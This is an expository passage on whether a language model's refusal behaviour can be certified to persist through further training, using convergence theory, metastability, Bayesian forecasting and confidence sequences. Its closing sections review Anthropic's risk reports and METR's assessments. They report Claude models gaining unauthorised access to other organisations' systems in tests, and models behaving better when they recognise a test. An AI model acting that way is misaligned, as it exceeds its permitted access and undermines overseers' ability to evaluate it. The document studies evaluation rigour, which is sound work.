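If the evaluator knew ρ, this would be a modulus of convergence. But the theorem proves only that some ρ exists for each run, and the bound depends heavily on it. With ν = 0.8, the sum is about 75 after a million steps. The weights are then within 0.013 of their limit if ρ = 1, within 0.16 if ρ = 2 and within 0.82 if ρ = 10. For ρ = 10, the bound would take more than 10^101 steps to fall to 0.01.

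The theorem still rules out the worst behaviour from computability theory, convergence as slow as that of Specker's sequence, which has no computable modulus. For each run the theorem covers, the bound holds for some whole number ρ, and anyone who knew ρ could compute the bound. However, the proof gives an evaluator no way to find ρ from the run.

The assumption that the weights remain bounded also concerns all future training, so checkpoints can't verify it. And the theorem doesn't cover the randomness in ordinary training. It requires the gradient over the whole data set, apart from errors that shrink as training goes on, whereas developers of language models estimate the gradient from a different batch of text at each step. Ibragimov and Jentzen point out that with random batches, a learning rate that doesn't shrink can prevent convergence even for quadratic losses, the simplest kind.

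*Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions* (Węgrzyn, 2026) proves rates for random gradients when the loss satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality everywhere. If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz version, the gradient doesn't change too abruptly, the noise stays about the same size and the learning rate shrinks like n^(−0.9), then with probability 1 the loss gap eventually stays below n^(−0.79). But the theorem doesn't give a step from which this holds, so an evaluator at step 20,000 can't tell whether the run has reached it. In some cases there are explicit limits on how often a noisy sequence can still fluctuate, but they support a weaker claim than convergence.

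### From weights to behaviour

An evaluator who can bound the remaining movement of the weights still has to work out what it could do to behaviour. This takes a margin and a Lipschitz constant. The margin is the difference between the current score and the pass mark. The Lipschitz constant, K, is a limit on how much the score can change per unit of movement in the weights. If

K × (remaining movement) < margin

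then every later verdict is a pass.

The developer's model scores 0.98 and the pass mark is 0.95, so the margin is 0.03. Suppose K is 5 and the contraction bound allows another 0.009 of movement. The score could then change by 0.045, which is more than the margin. After four more steps with q = 0.9, the remaining movement is at most 0.0059, so the score can change by less than 0.03 and the developer has a certificate.

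The share of refusals among 100 sampled replies has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps by 0.01 whenever one reply changes between refusing and complying. The developer could instead use the model's exact probability of refusing, which varies smoothly with the weights, or examine the reply one token at a time. Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and at every step of its refusal that token scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. If the remaining movement in the weights must change each score by less than 0.1, the model will pick the same first token. The second token will then follow the same text as before, so it will be the same too, and so on to the end of the refusal.

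A useful value of K can be hard to prove for a deep network. A simple method is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change and multiply the bounds. If each of 30 layers could double a change, the product would be about 1 billion, and a margin of 0.03 would allow only about 3 × 10^−11 of movement. The true value is probably often much smaller, since the layers rarely all magnify the same change, but for certification a smaller value must be proved for every set of weights that training could still reach.

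### When the weights never converge

These bounds don't help if the weights don't converge, and in deep learning they often don't. For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and one training example, and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), a standard loss for classification. The loss keeps falling as w grows and never reaches a minimum, so w grows forever. With a learning rate of 1, the nth step increases w by about 1/n, so w is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. This is the endless drift described at the start of the section, although the classifier gives the right answer from the first step on.

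The same thing can happen when a network learns numerical values. *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2022) discusses target functions that jump, for example from 0 to 1. A small network with the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp. A steeper ramp always fits better, so there are no best weights. If the loss approaches its lowest possible value, the weights must grow without bound.

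Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020), in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, prove that the error of ReLU networks fails to converge to its best possible value when depth grows much faster than width and developers don't try enough random starting points. The weights may well settle even then, although the title may suggest otherwise.

The failure begins with the starting weights. If all the weights and biases of one of the later hidden layers are negative, that layer outputs 0 for every input. Small changes to them don't change the output, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent never updates them. In a network with two units per layer, each of these layers has six weights and biases. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all six are negative is 1 in 64. With 100 such layers, the chance that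 at least one starts this way is 79%. With ten units per layer, the chance for each layer is only about 1 in 10^33.

So the theorem gives little reason to think that the weights of ordinary wide networks keep changing. It even allows certification from a single checkpoint in one case. If that checkpoint has a dead layer, the model will give every input the same output at each later step of gradient descent, though that output may change from step to step.

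*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) is closer to the objection. It treats training as a process whose weights need not converge, while certain quantities computed from the learned function may converge "in distribution", meaning that the share of time a quantity spends at each value settles even if the quantity keeps changing. This kind of convergence might be useful to know about, but it isn't eventual stability, because a model could pass 97% of its tests in the long run and never stop failing some of them.

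### Convergence in direction

Weights that go to infinity can still settle in direction, like an arrow from the origin that keeps getting longer while pointing more and more steadily one way. Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2026), in *On the gradient conjecture at infinity*, prove that the direction of such weights always settles under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, if the loss is continuously differentiable and "definable". Definable losses include those built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, but not functions that oscillate forever, such as a sine wave over the whole number line. Under these conditions, the direction turns through only a finite total angle during training, whether or not the weights stay bounded.

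For some classifiers, the direction of the weights determines every decision. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. The weights (300, 400) have the same direction as (3, 4), and they make every sum 100 times larger without changing its sign. Similarly, in a three-layer ReLU network without biases (constants added at each layer), doubling all the weights multiplies every output by 8, so the class with the highest output stays the same. If the direction of the weights converges, and the limiting direction puts an input clearly in one class, then from some point in training onward the classifier puts the input in that class too.

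An input is harder to certify if the limiting direction produces a tie on it, because the decision could in principle flip back and forth forever while the direction settles, as a pass/fail result can when a score converges to the pass mark. Whether gradient flow can make the decision flip infinitely often is closely related to the non-oscillation conjecture, which Do and colleagues describe as still open in most cases.

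A certificate would also need a limit on how far the weights can still turn. For a linear classifier, if the angle between the weights and an input is 60 degrees, the answer is "yes" and can't change until the weights turn at least 30 degrees more. A proof that they will turn less than that would certify the answer, even if their length grows forever. But Do and colleagues prove only that the total turning is finite, and an evaluator would need a numerical bound on the turning that remains.

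The theorem also differs from language model training in two other ways. It assumes gradient flow, which leaves out the finite steps and random batches of real training. And in many networks, including the usual language models, scaling all the weights together doesn't just scale the output, as it does in the three-layer example, so two sets of weights with the same direction can give different answers.

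### Learning rates that fall to zero

Developers can make the weights stop by lowering the learning rate to zero, but this alone doesn't show that the behaviour would survive further training. Suppose the loss falls at a constant slope of 1 as a weight w increases, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and is multiplied by 0.9 after each step. Then w moves by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and converges to a point 1 above where it started. The slope there is still 1, so w would start moving again if the developer set the learning rate back to 0.1.

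Proofs of convergence for random gradients usually exclude schedules in which the learning rate reaches zero at a planned time. Węgrzyn's conditions include that the learning rates add up to infinity, so that shrinking rates can't stop training early, and that their squares have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. Learning rates proportional to 1/n satisfy both conditions, but a schedule that reaches zero at a planned time fails the first.

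The lengths of recent moves can therefore be misleading. In plain gradient descent, the evaluator can divide each move by the learning rate to recover the gradient. This doesn't work with Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a steady gradient produces a move about as large as the learning rate whether the slope is steep or shallow.

A falling learning rate can still support a certificate for the rest of a particular schedule. Suppose the developer uses plain gradient descent, caps the length of each gradient at 1, and lowers the learning rate steadily from 0.0001 to zero over the last 100 steps. The weights can then move by at most about 0.005 in total. If K is 5, the score can change by at most about 0.025, which is within the margin of 0.03, so the model will pass at every remaining step. This proof assumes nothing about the shape of the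 loss beyond the value of K, but it stops applying once the developer begins another stage of training with a new schedule.

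## The view that a claim about a finite stretch should replace the limit

Some sequences converge even though no program can compute a rate of convergence for them, so an evaluator can't always get a certificate by studying a proof of convergence more closely. Researchers in proof mining, a branch of logic, therefore look for a weaker guarantee: a step by which the sequence must have begun a stretch of a requested length without changing, rather than a step after which it never changes again. They can often compute such a step from an ordinary proof of convergence, even when the proof gives no rate.

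The field goes back to Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s, and Ulrich Kohlenbach and others have developed it since the 1990s. Terence Tao later found some of the same ideas independently and popularised them in his essay *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (2007). Jeremy Avigad, Thomas Powell and others have since applied these ideas to averages, random processes and optimisation.

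### Metastability

A sequence of scores is metastable if it has a quiet stretch for every tolerance and every requested length:

∀ε > 0 ∀g ∃N ∀i, j ∈ [N, N + g(N)]: |s(i) − s(j)| ≤ ε

The function g sets how long the quiet stretch must be. If g(N) is always 1,000, the stretch must last 1,000 steps. If g(N) = N + 1, it must run from step N to step 2N + 1, so a later start requires a longer stretch.

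A sequence of scores is metastable if, for every ε > 0 and every function g, there is a step N such that no two scores from N to N + g(N) differ by more than ε. Every convergent sequence is metastable, because from some step on its scores never differ by more than ε. Arthan and Oliva (2020), in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem*, prove the converse by contradiction. If a sequence doesn't converge, then for some ε, after every step N there are two scores more than ε apart. Let g(N) be large enough that the stretch from N to N + g(N) includes both. Every such stretch then contains two scores more than ε apart, so the sequence isn't metastable. Metastability is therefore equivalent to convergence.

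The equivalence depends on allowing the requested length to grow with N. For example, the score ½ + ½ sin(ln t) swings between 0 and 1 forever, but each swing takes about 23 times as long as the one before. The score therefore stays nearly constant over some stretch of any fixed length, such as a million steps. But if the requested stretch runs from N to 10N, the score fails at a tolerance of 0.1, because it varies by more than 0.29 in every such stretch.

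For a single tolerance and a single computable request, finitely many tests can verify that a quiet stretch exists. The evaluator checks the stretch that starts at step 0, then the one that starts at step 1, and so on. If the sequence converges, this search must succeed. Avigad and Rute (2012), in *Oscillation and the Mean Ergodic Theorem for Uniformly Convex Banach Spaces*, point out that even a convergent computable sequence with no computable rate of convergence therefore has a computable metastable rate, which bounds the starting step N for each tolerance and request.

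But a search doesn't give the evaluator any advance notice. Kohlenbach and Safarik (2013) object in *Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability in analysis* that it also gives no information about how large N might be, and that its result depends on every detail of the sequence. They and others in the field look for bounds that depend on only a few facts, such as the range of the scores.

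### The finite convergence principle

Tao's main example is the theorem that every bounded monotone sequence converges. Its finite version, the finite convergence principle, gives an explicit bound. Suppose a sequence never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, and let h(N) = N + g(N) be the end of the stretch requested at N.

1. Divide the sequence into successive stretches, from 0 to h(0), from h(0) to h(h(0)), and so on.
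2. Because the sequence never falls, the largest difference within a stretch is the rise from its first step to its last.
3. If k stretches each rose by more than ε, the sequence would rise by more than kε in total. It can't rise by more than 1, so this is impossible if k is at least 1/ε.

At least one of the first 1/ε stretches (rounded up) is therefore quiet.

With a tolerance of 0.1, ten stretches are enough. If each stretch must run from N to 2N + 1, they are 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 7 and so on, up to 511 to 1,023. The value changes by at most 0.1 over at least one of them, so there is a suitable N no greater than 511.

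This bound holds for every monotone sequence between 0 and 1, including Specker's, which has no computable rate of convergence, but it can be very large. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same request needs 100 stretches, and the last starts at about step 6 × 10^29. The bound is much smaller if the stretch only has to last a fixed 1,000 steps. A quiet stretch must then start by step 9,000 for a tolerance of 0.1 and by step 99,000 for 0.01.

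The developer's record of the highest score so far never falls, so the principle applies to it. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and numbered from 0. Suppose the untrained model, at checkpoint 0, scores 0. The record is 0.02 at checkpoint 1, 0.61 at checkpoint 3, and 0.98 at checkpoints 7 and 15. The stretches from 0 to 1 and from 7 to 15 are quiet, but those from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 7 are not. The principle guarantees only one quiet stretch, and here the first one comes before the model has learned to refuse.

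### Counting fluctuations

The proof uses monotonicity only to limit how many times the sequence can change by ε or more. A sequence has k fluctuations of size ε if it contains k successive, non-overlapping pairs of steps, with scores at least ε apart in each pair. If a sequence has at most k such fluctuations, at least one of any k + 1 successive stretches contains none. A fluctuation bound therefore gives a metastable rate even if the sequence is not monotone.

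A rate of convergence gives a bound on the number of fluctuations. If all scores from step 500 on differ from one another by less than ε, every fluctuation of size ε or more begins before step 500, so there are at most 500.

Avigad and Rute study the mean ergodic theorem, which has a good fluctuation bound but no general rate of convergence. The theorem concerns linear maps on a Hilbert space, which generalises Euclidean space to any number of dimensions. If a map never increases distances and we apply it repeatedly to a point, the averages of the points visited converge.

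For example, suppose a point moves halfway round a circle of radius 1 in k steps and continues at the same pace. After k steps, its average position is still more than 0.6 from the centre, but after 2k steps it is exactly at the centre. Since k can be 10 or 10 billion, no single rate of convergence works for every map. Yet Avigad and Rute note that an earlier inequality limits the number of fluctuations to 625/ε², or 62,500 when ε = 0.1, for every such map and every starting point at distance 1 from the origin. They prove similar bounds for a wider class of spaces.

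### Learnable rates

Some families of sequences have no common fluctuation bound but still have a common metastable rate. In an example from Avigad and Rute, the jth sequence is 0 until its jth term, then switches j times between 0 and 1 and settles. Since j can be arbitrarily large, no single bound on the number of switches holds for the whole family.

We can again look for a quiet stretch from N to 2N + 1, starting from term 1. If j is greater than 3, the stretch from 1 to 3 is quiet. Otherwise there are at most three switches, so at least one of the four stretches 3 to 7, 7 to 15, 15 to 31 and 31 to 63 is quiet. So for each sequence, some N no greater than 31 works. But when j is a million, the quiet stretch from 1 to 3 is followed, much later, by a million switches.

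A learner can handle this family with a single correction. If the switches come at successive terms and the first is at term j, the last comes before term 2j, so the learner can change its guess to 2j. Kohlenbach and Safarik generalise this idea to a learner that guesses a step after which the sequence stays within the tolerance, and computes a new guess whenever a later term refutes the current one. The sequence has an effectively learnable rate if both the learner and a bound on its number of corrections are computable. This resembles Putnam's bounded changes of mind, except that the guesses are steps rather than yes-or-no answers.

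Kohlenbach and Safarik also construct a single sequence with a learnable rate but no computable fluctuation bound. In outline, if machine k halts after n steps, the sequence swings n times between 0 and 2^−k. With a tolerance of 0.1, only machines 0 to 3 matter, because the swings from the others are too small. From a swing, the learner can work out which machine halted and when, and so where that machine's swings end. It then moves its guess past them, so it needs at most four corrections, one for each machine.

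The number of swings is another matter. A program that could compute a limit on the swings of size 2^−k for every k would also limit how long machine k can run before halting, and so would solve the halting problem. (Avigad and Rute had sketched a similar sequence in which machine k causes k swings, but then one could add up the possible swings in advance.)

Another of Kohlenbach and Safarik's sequences has a computable metastable rate but no effectively learnable one. One computation, when it finishes, determines how many others can still disturb the sequence, so the learner can't compute a limit on its corrections. The four kinds of bound thus form a strict order, from strongest to weakest:

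| Bound | What it limits | Sequence with this bound but not the stronger one above |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of convergence | when the last change comes | |
| Fluctuation bound | how many changes there are | Specker's sequence |
| Learnable rate | how many guesses need correcting | swings that depend on a machine's running time |
| Metastable rate | when some quiet stretch starts | disturbances that depend on other computations |

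A learnable rate sometimes gives a fluctuation bound. This happens when the learner's new guesses don't jump too far ahead relative to the spacing of the fluctuations, so that only a limited number of fluctuations fit into each jump. Kohlenbach and Safarik show that this works for a proof of the mean ergodic theorem, but not for the known analysis of Halpern iteration, a related nonlinear method.

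### Random processes

Training involves random choices, so an evaluator may want a bound that holds with high probability. Some theorems about random events do give a rate. Arthan and Oliva show this for the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, which states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. For example, if the chance of failing at checkpoint n is at most 2^−n, the chance of any failure from checkpoint 10 onwards is at most 2^−9, or about 0.2%. For a related result, the Kochen–Stone theorem, Arthan and Oliva prove that no computable rate exists in general and give a computable metastable rate instead.

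*On Quantitative Convergence for Stochastic Processes* (Neri and Powell, 2024) shows how to get metastable rates for random processes by counting fluctuations. Suppose training runs average at most three fluctuations of size 0.1. Then among any 61 successive stretches, at least one has less than a 5% chance of containing a fluctuation. Otherwise the average number of fluctuations would be at least 61 × 0.05 = 3.05.

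They apply a related method to supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than the current value. A gambler's fortune in a casino is an example. Joseph Doob proved that supermartingales that never go below zero converge with probability 1, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no single rate holds for all of them.

Neri and Powell (2024), in *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, give an explicit bound. Let K be a number greater than 1 and greater than the expected starting value. Choose any series of successive stretches in advance. Then among roughly the first

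200 × (K / (λε))²

stretches, there is at least one in which the chance that two values differ by ε or more is less than λ.

Suppose a language model's loss were a supermartingale. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, so K can be 11. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the bound is 968 million stretches. If each lasts 1,000 steps, together they would be almost 700,000 times as long as the first training stage of Olmo 3. The bound has to cover every supermartingale with that starting value, so a particular training run might well have a suitable stretch much sooner, but the evaluator would need to know more about the run to prove it.

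### Stochastic gradient descent

Real training doesn't quite produce a supermartingale, because a noisy update can be expected to increase the loss slightly. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem allows for this. It covers non-negative random processes that satisfy

E[X(n+1) | past] ≤ (1 + A(n)) × X(n) − B(n) + C(n)

where the left side is the expected next value given the past. A(n) and C(n) are errors whose sums are finite, and B(n) is the progress made at step n. All three are non-negative. The theorem states that X converges with probability 1 and that the total progress is finite.

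The loss fits this pattern under standard assumptions. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of movement, the learning rate η is at most 1/L, and the batches give gradients that are correct on average, with an error variance of at most σ². The expected loss after a step is then at most

loss − (η/2) × ‖∇f‖² + (Lσ²/2) × η²

The middle term is the progress and the last term is the error. If the squared learning rates have a finite sum, the errors do too, and the theorem applies.

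Neri and Powell's version bounds the number of stretches needed, much as for supermartingales, with extra terms for the accumulated errors. If there is no randomness, the bound is far smaller. Suppose the starting value is below K, the product of all the factors 1 + A(n) is below P, and the sum of all the C(n) is below M. Then one of roughly the first

8P(K + M) / ε

stretches is quiet. With K = 11, P = 1.1, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 1,056 stretches. At 1,000 steps each, they would fit into Olmo 3's first training stage.

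The same paper also shows how to compute a number of steps within which an algorithm will probably get close to its target at least once, provided it makes at least a known amount of progress whenever it is far away. The algorithm could move away again afterwards, so this result too is weaker than convergence.

Many problems have more than one solution, which makes rates harder to find. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2026), in *Generalized Fluctuation Bounds for Stochastic Algorithms in the Presence of Compactness*, consider algorithms whose expected distance from every solution doesn't increase, apart from small errors. If the solution is unique, or the problem is regular enough in some other way, one can often compute a rate. Otherwise computable rates are impossible in general, even without randomness. The paper instead constructs a number Δ that depends on the request g, a tolerance and a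 probability λ, such that

P(no stretch from n to n + g(n) with n ≤ Δ is quiet) < λ

With probability greater than 1 − λ, a run therefore has a quiet stretch that starts by step Δ, though the timing may differ between runs. The bound requires some quantitative facts about the algorithm and the problem, but not the distribution of the random choices. The general construction is intricate, but Neri and colleagues expect it to be much simpler in straightforward cases.

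Neural networks generally don't meet the condition on distances. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function they compute, so a good set of weights usually has many equally good rearrangements. A step towards one can increase the distance to another.

### What an evaluator gains

Suppose someone proves that the developer's score can have at most nine fluctuations of size 0.1. The ten stretches from the finite convergence principle then apply to the score itself, so the evaluator knows that one of them will be quiet. But the evaluator can confirm that a particular stretch is quiet only by testing to its end, and a quiet stretch doesn't show that the score will stay quiet afterwards.

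The same reasoning applies to verdicts. Powell proves in *A note on the finitization of Abelian and Tauberian theorems* that the equivalence between convergence and metastability holds for any property of finite stretches, and "every verdict in this stretch is a pass" is such a property. A model is therefore eventually stable exactly when, for every request g, there is some N such that it passes at every step from N to N + g(N).

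The score described earlier tends to 1 and falls below the pass mark at most five times, but no general method can find the last fail of such a sequence. Five fails can occur in at most five of the six separate stretches 1 to 2, 3 to 6, 7 to 14, 15 to 30, 31 to 62 and 63 to 126, so the model passes every test in at least one of them. The evaluator can be certain of this before running any tests, but the model could still fail at test 1 billion.

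### Whether the theorems apply to behaviour

One objection is that behaviour scores don't satisfy the assumptions of these theorems. The developer's score falls from 0.96 to 0.93 between steps 4,000 and 5,000, so it isn't monotone. The share of replies that aren't refusals is a supermartingale only if no update can be expected to make refusals less common. But the optimizer reduces the loss, not this share, and a batch of instruction-following text could easily make the model refuse less.

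Even if the score doesn't satisfy the assumptions, the loss over the whole data set plausibly does, given the conditions on the gradient, noise and learning rates above. But a stable loss is poor evidence that the model's behaviour is stable. If text like the developer's request makes up a millionth of the data, a change of 5 in the loss on that text changes the overall loss by only 0.000005. The model could switch from refusing to complying without any noticeable change in the overall loss.

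A bound on how far the weights move would be more useful. If the weights travel a total distance of at most D during training, and the score has Lipschitz constant K with respect to the weights, then the score can have at most KD/ε fluctuations of size ε. With K = 5, D = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 100 fluctuations. The evaluator would still need to prove the values of K and D, but would not need to prove when the weights move.

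## The view that a forecast and a frozen model are enough

Developers release language models without proving any of these bounds. They rarely need to know where training would end up, because they stop at some step, freeze a checkpoint, test it and release it. If the weights change later, they test again. On this view, a developer needs good evidence about one set of weights and, if training continues, a forecast that reaches as far as the next test.

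Freezing the model makes the original question about the nerve agent request almost trivial to answer. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and runs on the same hardware and software, it gives the same reply to the same text every time. One refusal then certifies that the model will refuse that exact request as long as its weights don't change. The undecidability results don't rule this out, because there is no further training for the claim to cover.

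### Forecasting the next stretch of training

A developer who wants to train further can estimate how likely the behaviour is to last until the next test. An interval between two neighbouring checkpoints is called quiet if the test result is the same at both. In the simplest model, every interval has the same chance p of a change in result, independently of the others. The developer doesn't know p and starts with a uniform prior, treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

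For a given p, the chance that n intervals are all quiet is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

Likewise, the chance that n + m intervals are all quiet is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m intervals are quiet, given that the first n were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1, this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

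After 99 quiet intervals, the chance that the next 10 are all quiet is 100/110, or about 0.91. For the next 100 it is 100/200, or 0.5, and for the next 9,900 it is 0.01. The chance tends to 0 as the number of future intervals grows, so this forecast can support a claim about a finite horizon but not a claim of permanence. Even a finite horizon must be short, because to be 95% confident the developer needs a quiet record about 19 times as long as the period being forecast. With 99 quiet intervals, that period is only five intervals.

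Testing the same stretch more often barely changes the forecast, which depends mainly on how long the model has been quiet compared with how long it has to stay quiet. If the developer had tested ten times as often, the record would contain 990 quiet intervals and the next stretch 1,000, and the forecast would be 991/1,991, still about 0.5.

### Giving permanence a chance

The forecast's limit of zero comes from the choice of prior, not from evidence about training. A uniform prior gives probability 0 to p being exactly 0, and for any p above 0 a change will come eventually, so the developer has ruled out permanence before seeing any checkpoints.

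A developer who thinks that behaviour might really settle can give permanence a starting probability w and spread the rest evenly over the other values of p. If behaviour is permanent, n quiet intervals are certain. Otherwise, their chance is 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, a record of n quiet intervals in total multiplies the starting odds of permanence by n + 1:

odds after n quiet intervals = (n + 1) × w/(1 − w)

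With w = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9. After 99 quiet intervals they are 100 to 9, a probability of 0.92 that the verdict never changes again. Other starting values lead to very different conclusions from the same 99 intervals:

| Starting probability of permanence | Next 10 quiet | Next 100 quiet | No change ever again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
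| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The forecasts for the next 10 intervals are all between 0.91 and 1, so people who disagree about permanence can still agree about the near future. The forecasts in the last column range from 0 to 0.99, entirely because of the developer's choice of w.

The high numbers in that column also depend on the uniform prior. It gives hardly any weight to very small values of p, so 99 quiet intervals count heavily against the alternatives to permanence. Suppose the developer instead starts with 10% on permanence, 10% on a p of one in a million per interval, and 80% spread evenly over all values of p. After 99 quiet intervals, permanence and the one-in-a-million chance each have a probability of about 48%. The developer can't tell them apart from the test results, because both make 99 quiet intervals almost certain.

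### When the chance of a change isn't constant

The developer's own table already casts doubt on a constant chance. Its 19 intervals contain three changes of verdict, all between steps 3,000 and 6,000, followed by 14 quiet intervals. If the developer counts only those 14, the chance that the next ten are quiet is 15/25, or 0.6. If p has been the same throughout, the three changes count too, and the chance is

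17/21 × 18/22 × … × 26/30 ≈ 0.18

Leaving out the early changes means assuming that training entered a calmer phase at step 6,000. That is plausible, but the developer chose the starting point after seeing where the changes stopped, which makes the record look better than it is.

If the chance of a change falls quickly enough, the behaviour is likely to become permanent. Suppose the chance of a change in the kth interval is 1/k². The probability of no change after interval n is then n/(n + 1), or 0.99 for n = 99. If the chance is 1/k instead, the probability of no change in the next m intervals is n/(n + m), which tends to 0 as m grows, much as in the original forecast. The developer needs some reason to expect the faster decline, such as a shrinking learning rate.

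The chance can also jump when a new stage of training begins, since the new stage brings new data and often a new learning rate. The smallest OLMo-2 model's score had been flat for hundreds of thousands of steps, then quadrupled after midtraining. A record from one stage is weak evidence about the next, unless the developer has watched other models go through the same transition.

### Looking at the results more than once

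Developers also test one frozen model many times, with new wordings or new harmful requests, and look at the results as they come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the developer chooses the sample size in advance and calculates the interval once. Each further look adds another chance of missing the true value, so with ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses it is about 19%. That chance approaches 100% if the looks continue forever.

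A confidence sequence solves this problem. It consists of intervals C(1), C(2), C(3) and so on, one for each number of replies, such that

P(C(t) contains the true value for every t) ≥ 0.95

The developer can look after every reply and stop at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting that the model will refuse. To test whether the model's failure rate is at least 1%, the gambler starts with $1 and bets everything on a refusal each time, at odds that are fair if the rate is exactly 1%. Each refusal multiplies the gambler's money by 1/0.99, and a failure to refuse wipes it out. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds $1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. After 299 refusals in a row,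 the gambler has more than $20, and the developer can reject every failure rate of 1% or more with at most a 5% risk of error.

This gambler loses everything after a single failure. A more cautious gambler could stake half the money each time. Reaching $20 would then take 595 refusals in a row, but a failure would only halve the fortune, and another 138 refusals would recover the loss. The developer can run a bet like this against every possible failure rate at once. The rates not yet rejected form a confidence sequence, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

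"For every t" refers to the length of testing, not training. If the replies come from successive checkpoints, similar methods can bound the average failure rate so far, but an average of 1% over 20 checkpoints could mean no failures at the first 19 and a 20% failure rate at the latest one. The guarantee also covers only requests drawn from the same source as the test requests, and it assumes that the replies are marked correctly. Very low failure rates take many tests to rule out, and rejecting a rate of one in a million requires about 3 million refusals without a failure.

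### When developers test

In practice, companies decide for themselves when to repeat many of their tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the original version called for evaluations every three months, and the company completed one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations.

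Under the simple forecast, doubling the time to the next test roughly doubles the chance that the model's behaviour will change before then. But a rushed test may miss a change that has already happened, making it look as if nothing changed during the interval.

The old policy also relied on a kind of forecast. It mentioned a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It used observations and rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), however, lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

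Since February 2026, the policy has provided for these Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's deployed models. A revision in May refined the rules for updating the assessment of a single model between reports. The August report covers the company's models as of mid-July, including one then available only inside the company, so its claims apply to particular sets of weights, not to whatever further training might produce. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that, in that earlier report, Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such an argument can work if the scope excludes changes that would make the old evidence irrelevant, but somebody has to check that each new model falls within it.

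Outside testers also compare checkpoints, though seldom many from one run. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do. METR therefore couldn't use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It relied instead on a forecast from the trend across earlier models, along with a small amount of further information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5 was a roughly expected advance.

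### How far such evidence reaches

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

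That last reason, like the developer's record, is an absence of known incidents, and it is only as reliable as the search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of an incomplete search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The fourth incident happened in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's observation, but a log of known incidents would have had no entry for that model for seven months.

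METR's most recent review covers the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give the same conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

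Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

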